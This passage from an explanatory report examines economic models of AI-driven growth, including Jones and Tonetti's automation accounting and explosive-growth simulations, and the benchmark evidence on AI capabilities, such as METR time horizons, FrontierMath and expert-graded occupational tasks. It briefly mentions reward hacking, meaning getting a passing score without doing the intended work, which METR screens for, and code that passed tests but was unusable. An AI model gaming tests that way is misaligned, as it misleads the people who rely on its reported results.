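Jones and Tonetti then work out an extreme case. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now make up a share s of GDP, and the output of all other tasks stayed the same, total output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Work that people could do remotely on a computer might be half of all paid labour, or a third of GDP. Making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 19% with an elasticity of 0.3 (the source draft gives 18%, apparently a rounding error).

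*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports a later calculation from Jones's article in that journal. In this calculation, AI replaces half of all inputs, but GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives this result if the elasticity is 0.2. With an elasticity of 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

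Output also depends on what the freed workers do next. In the remote-work example, automation takes over all the tasks of half the workforce. If those people moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. Office workers can't all quickly become electricians or nurses, so the 19% figure is a better guide to the first years than to the long run.

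### Estimates for the next ten years

Forecasts for a single decade usually avoid the elasticity altogether. They concern total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined quantity of labour and capital. TFP grows when the economy produces more without more workers or machines. If the cost savings from a new technology are small,

gain in TFP ≈ share of costs affected × average saving on those costs

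Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) takes this approach. In the figures that Shenk quotes, AI affects about 5% of output and raises TFP by 0.71% over ten years, which is less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. The average saving on the affected tasks must therefore be about 14%. The estimate is low because AI affects few tasks and saves a modest amount on each, not because of weak links.

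Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks supports an even lower estimate, because savings measured on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones. The distinction depends more on how messy a task is and how easily its result can be verified than on how long it takes, so a task that takes weeks could still be easy in his sense.

*AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?*, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's 2024 reply to Acemoglu, questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, or about 7% over ten years, according to Jones and Tonetti's summary. That is about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, but the same multiplication can produce it with different inputs. For example, an AI that affected 16% of costs and saved 44% on them would produce a 7% gain. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many tasks AI will reach within the decade and how much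 it will save on them, and neither number was known in 2024.

### Why the switch to machines adds nothing by itself

Jones and Tonetti look at a longer period and ask how much of past growth came from automation. In their model, either people or machines can do any task, and each gets better at it at its own rate. A firm uses whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker makes a weld for $10 and a robot could do it for $12, but the robot's cost falls by 5% a year. After about three and a half years the costs are equal and the firm switches, saving nothing at first. Ten years later the robot makes the weld for $6, which is 40% less than the worker's original cost.

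The switch itself therefore adds nothing to TFP, but it moves the task from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. Jones and Tonetti show that this holds for the whole economy as long as costs change smoothly. TFP growth is then

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus everything else that affects productivity, such as better products or a worse allocation of resources. Capital's share of income measures how much of production benefits from machines improving faster.

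AI might violate the assumption of smooth change. If a new system suddenly does a task for a tenth of what a person costs, the firm immediately saves 90% of the cost of that task, and the switch itself adds to TFP. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that such a jump would count as a gain from automation, though their historical accounting leaves it out.

Jones and Tonetti use national accounts to estimate how much faster machines improve than people. In American private business, effective labour per worker (labour productivity adjusted for workers' share of income) grew by 2.3% a year from 1950 to 2023. Automation adds to this growth because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks, so each remaining task gets more labour. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. With an elasticity of 0.3, that contributes 1.7/(1 − 0.3) = 2.4 percentage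 points, slightly more than the whole 2.3%. This leaves a baseline of about −0.1% a year for people's own improvement at tasks. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, 1.3 points faster than the baseline, and capital earned 35% of income. Machines must therefore have improved faster than people by about 1.3/0.35, or 3.6 points a year when calculated from unrounded figures.

They repeat the calculation for five industries. The last column gives the part of TFP growth that the economy or industry would have lost if the set of automated tasks had stayed the same since 1950 (private business and agriculture) or 1987 (the others).

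| | Human tasks automated per year | TFP growth per year | Machines' lead in yearly improvement | TFP growth lost without further automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1.7% | 1.2% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture | 2.0% | 3.3% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers | 4.2% | 12.8% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles | 2.4% | 1.7% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.5 points | 50% |
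| Software | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 50% |

The 87% is so high because machines in this hypothetical history improve only at the tasks they already did in 1950. Those tasks become so cheap that capital's share of income falls almost to zero, instead of reaching the actual 42%, and further improvement has almost no effect. The same thing happens in the two-task example when R rises and C stays fixed.

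How much past growth automation caused therefore depends on the definition. The share is zero if only the moment of the switch counts, and 87% if all of machines' later gains on tasks automated after 1950 count. A later starting year gives a smaller share because the gains have had less time to build up. The freeze also assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly, even though inventors would have had less reason to improve machines that nobody could put to new uses.

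The estimates have also changed between versions. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti estimated that machines improve at least 5 points faster than people, compared with at least 3 in the March version, and attributed essentially all TFP growth since 1950 to further automation. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of their February talk, puts automation's contribution to past economic growth at around half.

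### Two doubtful steps in the historical estimate

National accounts don't record how many tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate automation. For each sector, the tool listed 100 to 150 essential tasks and estimated how far each was automated in different years. The average estimate for private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

This is a weak basis for such a precise calculation. The average counts every task equally, as the model requires, but the result still depends on how finely the list divides the work. The instructions also limit the list to tasks that people already did in 1950. This leaves out new kinds of human work, and including them would slow the rise in the automated share. Jones and Tonetti leave them out because they treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks, so that ploughing with a satellite-guided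 tractor is still tilling the soil. But repairing a computer is harder to fit into a list of tasks from 1950. In the published instructions for motor vehicles, the quantity to estimate is the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture.

The January draft calls the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in the results, and the March draft says the exercise will be repeated many times to measure how much the answers vary. The March draft also tests a case in which machines took over tasks at half the estimated rate. Machines' lead over people then drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. The draft gives no new figure for the growth lost by freezing automation, but with a lead of 0.1 points, the same method would guarantee a loss of less than 0.05 points a year, out of 1.2.

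The other doubtful step is Jones and Tonetti's assumption that the tasks machines take over next use, on average, at least as much labour as the other tasks people still do. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find hard, such as chess or complex mathematics, tend to be easy for machines, while things people find easy, such as walking and seeing, tend to be hard for them. By this reasoning, tasks that people do slowly use a lot of labour, and machines are likely to take them over early.

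But the paradox is about difficulty, and a difficult task may use little labour because it seldom comes up. Jones and Tonetti must also assume that a task's importance is unrelated to how good people are at it. If the newly automated tasks used only half as much labour as the average human task, the estimate would change exactly as if the automation rate were halved, because the formula multiplies the two. An error in either step could remove nearly all of the 3.6 points, and errors in both could add up. But if those tasks used more labour than average, machines' lead would be even larger than estimated.

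The choice of elasticity matters less. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, machines still improve 2.2 points faster than people, and freezing automation in 1950 still removes 57% of TFP growth. With 0.5, machines improve 6.2 points faster, and the freeze removes 134% of TFP growth, so productivity would have fallen.

### When machines can do every task

Jones and Tonetti build on the model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, 2019), in which neither people nor machines get better at any particular task. Productivity grows because machines become able to do more tasks, and the speed at which this happens is an assumption.

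Even a share that approaches 100% need not make growth accelerate. In a simple version of this model, effective labour is proportional to

(1/(1 − β))^(1/(1 − σ))

where β is the automated share of tasks. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year and the elasticity is 0.3, effective labour grows by 2/(1 − 0.3), or about 2.9% a year. It keeps growing at that rate whether people do half of the tasks or one in a thousand. The switch itself adds to output here, because machines are already cheaper when they first become able to do a task.

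If machines can do everything, however, output depends only on capital, and people can use output to make more capital. Suppose the economy invests 20% of its output, 5% of its capital wears out each year and a unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output a year. Capital then grows by 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3% a year. If machines become twice as productive, capital grows by 11% a year. No fixed supply of human work limits this growth, so it keeps accelerating as machines improve. Aghion and colleagues find that such explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

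If people must always do some tasks, however few, the ceiling on output remains. Jones and Tonetti give the example of an economy where machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, this multiplies output by 3.6 if the amount of labour in each remaining task stays the same. Output would rise further if workers moved into those tasks, but after that, output per person could grow only as fast as people got better at them. People might still be needed for decades for tasks such as calming an elderly patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building.

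This is why the last few percent of tasks have a disproportionate effect on growth. Full automation is also demanding because machines must do every *needed* task. Even then, land or minerals can limit output, as Korinek and Suh's example of a fixed resource shows.

### Whether automated research speeds up the slow tasks

Machines could also help invent better machines, which might remove the weak links sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, new ideas make machines more productive, so firms automate more tasks and output rises. A constant fraction of output funds research, so research grows as output does. Research uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production also automates research.

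But ideas get harder to find, which works against this. The number of new ideas each year is proportional to S/Q², where S is research spending and Q is the stock of ideas. If the stock doubles, the same spending produces a quarter as many new ideas.

The balance between the two forces comes down to one number, Φ. In the long run, each extra 1% of output leads to a further Φ% through research and automation. If Φ is below one, the successive rounds get smaller, and output per person ends up growing at

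Φ · n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above one, the rounds get larger and growth explodes. This applies to a middle case in which the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.

Jones and Tonetti run the simulation with two different speeds of machine improvement.

| | AI continues past automation | Whole economy becomes like the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
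| Machines' lead in yearly improvement | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Nearly 10% a year by 2040 |
| Φ | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Long run | 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |

In the first simulation, income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. Whether machines eventually do all tasks, nearly all of them, or never more than 97% makes no visible difference for about 75 years. In the second simulation, the explosion still takes about 40 years, and it doesn't happen if people must always do some of the essential tasks. The model no longer describes a real economy when income becomes infinite, because a real economy would run short of energy or materials first.

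The 19% for the long run is extremely fragile. With Φ at 0.90 instead of 0.95, growth would settle at 9%, and with Φ at 1 it would explode. Jones and Tonetti also give a rough formula that shows where Φ comes from:

Φ ≈ (human improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / output growth

People improve by 0.5% a year and output grows by 3%, so Φ reaches one when machines take over 1.75% of the remaining human tasks each year. The historical estimate is 1.7%. If the true rate were half that and nothing else changed, Φ would be about 0.57 and income per person would eventually grow by 1.3% a year. ChatGPT's answers about past automation therefore largely determine whether the model predicts explosive growth, a boom or a slowdown.

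Slides from May by Jones (2026), also titled *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, give newer results than the March draft. The first simulation's slow path is almost unchanged. The fast simulation, now called "Moore's Law everywhere" after the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, reaches growth of 13% a year.

In this model, faster research speeds up the automation of slow tasks only by making machines better at everything. An idea raises machine productivity by the same percentage on every task, so an idea about software helps automate dementia care as much as an idea about dementia care does. The tasks that machines are worst at are therefore still automated last. Suppose machines are 100 times further from taking over one task than another. If they improve 3.6% a year faster than people and relative costs stay the same, they take over the harder task 128 years after the easier one. At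 9.5%, the delay is 48 years. Feedback from research shortens these delays by raising the rate of improvement over time, and growing wages also shorten them.

Research may also have weak links. Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. If an AI system makes calculations almost instant but people take as long as before to choose a question or run an experiment, research speeds up much less than the calculations do.

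### Objections from people who expect faster growth

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) suggests five changes to the model, most of which would make growth faster. One is to let inventors concentrate on the weak links, where a better machine would be worth the most. This describes companies' behavior reasonably well, and the model can't represent it because it has a single stock of ideas. But companies also had this incentive between 1950 and 2023, so Jones and Tonetti could reply that their historical automation rate already reflects it. Coey's objection is stronger if AI makes research easier to redirect than it was in that period.

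He also doubts that scientists will keep finding ideas in the same way once AI helps them search and combine earlier work. The model is very sensitive to such a change. If new ideas became proportional to S/Q instead of S/Q², Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and the simulation that extrapolates past trends would become explosive too. Coey acknowledges that he has only anecdotal evidence of this change so far. A related suggestion is to model ideas about AI separately from other ideas, so that AI systems that improve AI could progress faster than the rest of the economy. That would speed up the automation of whatever AI can do, though tasks that also need a body or a person's trust could still limit total automation.

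Coey's remaining two proposals concern how people and machines share a task. He would add "digital workers", AI systems that a company can multiply by investing in them. Jones and Tonetti's model already counts any machine that can replace a person at a task as capital, so adding digital workers changes little unless they suddenly become able to do many tasks. He also thinks that people and AI often do a task together, which would make people better at the slow tasks. Jones and Tonetti would divide these tasks further. In their view, a computer doesn't make a person better at the purely human part, just as a graduate without a computer can't write essays much better today than in 1950. Dividing tasks this way makes the model cleaner, but it's hard to do when a person and an AI system take turns revising the same paragraph. Coey hasn't built a model with any of these changes, so it's unclear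 how much faster growth would be.

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts most of the theory but predicts that the weak links will disappear much sooner. It predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at every task that growth requires. People might keep some other work, perhaps including dementia care, but in its view growth doesn't depend on that work. The post therefore predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case. It argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human.

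His forecast would require automation to accelerate enormously. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 19% of tasks in 2023. To reduce that to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about 42% of the remaining tasks each year, ten times the rate in the computer sector. He replies that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023 and therefore miss the arrival of AI that can learn many kinds of task. That gap is real, but his evidence for the new trend is mainly METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks. METR also found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, which is a reason not to extend the trend to plumbing. Jones makes a similar point in his slides with self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a robot race in 2005.

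The claim about the elasticity is only partly right. If energy or raw materials become the weak links, output still depends on how easily the economy can substitute other things for them, and the blogger himself expects energy to limit growth after 2030. He is right that Jones and Tonetti's model produces explosive growth once machines can do everything, so he disagrees with them mainly about when that will happen.

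Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. Two people can therefore agree on how quickly AI will master open-ended tasks and still expect very different growth, if only one of them thinks the remaining human tasks will limit total output.

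## Tests scored automatically: task length, domain and messiness

All of these models require estimates of how fast machines improve at each type of task, and most of the evidence comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to each AI system, and a computer program usually scores the results. Automatic scoring makes it easy to test every new system, but it excludes tasks whose success only a person can judge.

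### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI system. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow attempt has less influence than it would on an ordinary average. As METR points out, these people start without background knowledge of the task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and somebody who already knew the project might need far less time.

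Each task must also be a single connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. By this rule, addressing two thousand envelopes doesn't count as a long task.

The AI system then attempts each task six times, and a program decides whether each attempt succeeded. METR's staff also check suspicious attempts for reward hacking, which means getting a passing score without doing the intended work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

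log-odds of success = b · log₁₀(h/t)

where t is the time the task takes people and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the system has an even chance. The number b is the size of the success-duration slope: if a task takes people ten times longer, the log-odds of success fall by b. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* gives an average slope of about 0.6 per doubling of task length, which is 2.0 for a tenfold increase. With that slope, a system with a five-hour horizon completes 98% of three-minute tasks, 88% of 30-minute tasks and 12% of 50-hour tasks. Occupational tasks graded by experienced workers show a flatter slope.

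The curve averages over large differences between tasks of the same length. METR put the horizon of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on each of these tasks, six attempts would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of them, so something other than length decided most of the outcomes.

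### Measured horizons and how fast they grow

In January 2026, METR introduced a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The table shows three results from METR's data file as of October 2026, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
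| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |

The 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding what to delegate. Between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, but the 80% horizon grew by only 6% because the fitted curve became flatter, with b falling from about 1.9 to 1.4. The 80% horizon rose soon afterwards, to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

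Work that nobody checks needs even higher reliability. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short. If b is 2.0 and the curve still holds at 99%, the 99% horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. A system with a five-hour 50% horizon would then succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half or less.

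METR estimated that the horizon doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days across models since 2023 and every 89 days across models since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year. METR made these estimates before March 2026, when it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, so the corrected doubling times should be slightly longer.

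The choice of tasks had a larger effect. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The models hadn't changed, but two versions of GPT-4 now scored 35% and 57% lower, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. To find the length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the system usually completes and some that it usually fails. The best systems now complete some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only 5 of those 31, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. In the original study, according to the blog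 emptysqua.re, people ran out of time after eight hours, which made longer tasks hard to time.

Once the 50% point lies beyond most of the tasks, its position depends on the shape of the curve. For a system that completes 70% of eight-hour tasks, the horizon is 21 hours if b is 2.0 and 32 hours if b is 1.4. This is why METR's results have become more sensitive to choices in the analysis.

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.5 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the fastest of METR's three rates. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. But much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and the models attempted the same ones, so the ranking of Opus 4.6 above Opus 4.5 is more certain than either model's horizon.

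In January, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she doesn't take the 12-hour result for Opus 4.6 literally, but she still concludes that her forecast was much too cautious.

Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis, allowing for such errors in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between individuals would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

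An error that multiplies every task's length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time, because it multiplies every model's horizon by that factor and leaves the ratios between horizons the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If the strongest people attempted the hardest tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short and the horizon has grown faster than METR measured. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous blogger, couldn't test this and asked METR for the data.

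### Comparing different kinds of work

METR's own tasks can't show whether AI systems improve as fast outside software and related fields. In July 2025, METR tried to find out using nine existing benchmarks. It chose benchmarks with public scores for many leading AI systems and some information about how long the tasks take people.

| Type of task | Tests include | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
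|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths, programming | GPQA, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving | Data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving system | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | Video-MME, CG-Bench | No meaningful horizon | None |

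Computer use was apparently behind software but improving at a similar speed. METR estimated the gap at about two years, which is consistent with three doublings a year. Driving improved more slowly. Its measure of reliability doubled only 0.6 times a year, so if the software horizon doubles three times a year, the ratio between the two grows fivefold each year. METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

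Machines were furthest behind on computer use, which a person would find the most routine work in the table. In OSWorld, an AI system operates ordinary programs from images of the screen, and someone who knows the program can mostly follow familiar steps. A contest problem in mathematics also has a known answer, but the solver has to find a method.

Poor tools may explain part of this. OSWorld's developers traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which better software might fix. But systems also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure rather than just a screenshot.

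The similar doubling time for computer use is much less certain than the difference in level. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, and converting those into horizons requires knowing how steeply success falls with task length, so it assumed the same slope as in its own task suite. Suppose every task takes people two minutes and a system completes 20% of them. If the slope, b, is 2.0, the system's horizon is 24 seconds, but if b is 1.0, it is only 5 seconds.

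A wrong slope also distorts the estimated rate of progress. If the true slope is twice as steep as the assumed one, the horizon has doubled only half as often as METR's method suggests. For LiveCodeBench, a programming test, METR also had more detailed results, and found that the assumed slope was too shallow and made progress look faster than it was. The human times for OSWorld are approximate too, since METR took them from the lengths of demonstrations and adjusted them for people's 72% success rate.

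METR also had only one field with very short horizons, so it couldn't tell whether fields that start far behind tend to catch up, stay behind or stall. METR notes that the date of full automation probably depends on the last skills machines learn, much as output in the growth models depends on the weak links. None of the benchmarks tests open-ended work as a category. Most of their tasks have a set goal and a known standard of success, so the comparison shows how progress varies by subject but not by openness.

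### Messy tasks

In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for messiness, giving a task one point for each of 16 features of real work it had, such as irreversible mistakes, a changing environment, limited resources or no way to check one's answer. AI systems did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks predicted, with success falling by about 8% per point. But the researchers found similar improvement over time on the messier and cleaner halves of the tasks, and no sign that progress on the messier half had stopped.

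If that pattern is general, machines would improve at messy tasks as quickly as at clean ones, but messiness would still delay automation by some months or years.

However, the messier half wasn't very messy. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper would score somewhere between 9 and 15. The test shows that a little messiness doesn't change the trend, but it can't show whether the trend holds for work such as research or management. Nearly all of the tasks also had to be ones a program could score, which excluded most work whose quality is a matter of judgement.

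### Code that passes tests and code that people can use

Judgement matters even in programming, where automatic tests are most common. An automatic test can check whether code gives the right output, but a company also needs code that its staff can understand and maintain. METR found that AI agents do substantially worse when a person assesses their work as a whole than when an algorithm scores it.

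This August 2025 comparison used 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from earlier that year, passed the projects' own tests on 38% of them. METR's staff then read the code and found none of it ready to use. The usual problems were missing tests for the new code, poor documentation and formatting that broke the project's rules. They estimated that fixing the code that passed would take another 20 to 30 minutes on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

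The success rate was therefore 38% by one standard and zero by the other. Neither figure measures the economic value well. A developer who took over the passing code could save up to two thirds of the work, minus the time needed to read it. That saving is valuable, but the developer would still have to finish the task. The sample is also small, and the model is old.

In March 2026, METR published a similar comparison for newer agents, using SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of repairs to open-source software. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. None were acceptable in the earlier comparison, but the tasks and reviewers were different, so the gap between the two results doesn't measure how much agents improved. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as human contributors normally do, so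 some of the rejected changes might have needed only one more round of revision.

METR has since tested work that depends more on judgement. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to automating AI research. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

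In one of the new tasks, models designed tests for AI systems. METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Presumably a design can meet that bar without being useful to a researcher. A few grades on such a scale also aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks.

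### Hard mathematics and ordinary computer work

Machines can improve quickly even at tasks that people find very difficult, such as research-level mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The best AI system solved about 5% of them when the tier appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*.

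The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Some early systems may have given correct answers that the scoring program rejected. But even if 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the best early system had answered all of them correctly, its score would have been below 50%, so most of the improvement must be real.

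Astra did far worse on mathematical problems that nobody had solved. Epoch AI gave it a fixed budget for 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it solved two, or 3%. Somebody has already found the answer to every FrontierMath problem, but an open problem may need a method that nobody has invented, and the conjecture may be false.

Any list of open problems also leaves out those that people or earlier AI systems have solved, so the remaining ones are unusually hard. A low score on such a list can therefore occur even when progress is fast. Two solutions may even be a considerable advance, since none of the listed problems had been solved before. The result still shows that near-perfect performance on difficult closed problems doesn't carry over to research, even within mathematics.

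Meanwhile, machines continued to lag on some work that most office employees could do. One example is OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use, when only fully completed tasks count. This scoring is demanding because mistakes accumulate. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't recover from an error, completes a 20-step task only 36% of the time. Partial credit would give it a much higher score, but a half-completed order form may be useless. People don't find ordinary computer work harder than Tier 4 mathematics, so something else must explain why machines do worse at it.

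### What automatic scoring selects for

Epoch AI has argued that benchmarks contain too many clean, closed tasks, where the instructions include everything needed and the answer is easy to check. Lee contrasts these with workplace tasks that depend on other tasks and other people. Goals can change during the work, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

Careful maintenance of a benchmark can widen the gap between its tasks and real work. When METR moved to its 228-task suite, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53 others, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring contained errors or a system could easily cheat. These changes made the test fairer, but confusing instructions are common at work, and the person doing the job usually has to sort them out.

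Tasks that a program can score are also easier to train on. AI companies extensively use reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for code and mathematics because a computer can check the results quickly. It works less well for choosing a research topic, because finding out whether the choice was good may take years. Benchmarks may therefore exaggerate how fast machines are improving at other work, as well as how good they already are.

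METR acknowledged in 2025 that it didn't know whether AI's time horizon on real tasks trails its horizon on benchmarks by a constant factor or grows at a different rate. A constant factor would mean a constant delay, as with screen work. But if the horizon on real tasks started 40 times shorter and doubled every eight months, while the horizon on test tasks doubled every four, it would be 113 times shorter after one year and 320 times shorter after two. Naam uses company records, such as those in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), to argue that the gap is widening.

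Another objection is that an hour of human time doesn't represent the same difficulty in every field, and video is the clearest case. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. From this, METR extrapolated that its success rate would drop below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. That doesn't mean the model could do 16 hours of connected work, because a question about a long video may concern only a few moments, which a person could skip to.

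METR tested whether irrelevant footage was the reason by running a smaller model on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video matters for the answer. The length of the relevant part made little or no difference either. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, where the success of OpenAI's o1 model had no significant relation to how much a job paid.

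METR left a benchmark out of its main comparison if, for most models, success barely depended on how long the tasks take humans. This is sensible, because a time horizon means little for such tasks. But the similar doubling times therefore apply only to fields where longer tasks are harder for machines.

The moving-boundary models have the same problem because they place all tasks on one scale. The time a task takes a person can't serve as that scale if the best systems can complete programming tasks that take people hours but fail at clicking through menus, which takes people minutes. A forecaster would need a separate boundary for each kind of work, and automatic tests have provided usable boundaries mainly for software, mathematics and science questions.

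## Trials graded by experienced workers

A computer program can't check whether a training plan would suit a factory's staff or whether a shift rota would keep a hotel running. To test AI on such work, researchers ask people experienced in the job to grade its output. These trials cover many more occupations than automatic tests, but they are slow and expensive, and the scores depend on how strictly people grade.

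### Thousands of written tasks from ordinary jobs

The largest of these trials comes from MIT FutureTech, a university research group. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested 41 language models on 6,648 tasks from O\*NET and collected 60,845 gradings of the models' answers. The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, so the trial doesn't include the best current systems.

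O\*NET describes tasks in a few words, such as "assign duties to workers, and schedule shifts". Mertens and colleagues had GPT-5 turn each description into specific examples of about 150 words or fewer. One example of the scheduling task is to write a weekend rota for a 150-room hotel with a wedding on Saturday, a broken lift, two absent housekeepers and a limit of 760 working hours. Five of the models answered each example, in no more than 700 words.

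A person with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that the example was realistic, then graded the five answers from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would see them. The same person also estimated how long the task would take a human. Graders were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for survey participants, and weren't told that AI had written the answers. The researchers threw out and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and implausible time estimates.

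An answer graded 4 to 6 is useful after editing. Mertens and colleagues define success as a grade of 7 or more, which means that a manager would accept the answer unchanged. Success in this sense is close to delegation, since a person only has to check the result.

| Standard | Grade | Answers that met it | Success-duration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient | 7 or more | 60.0% | −0.27 |
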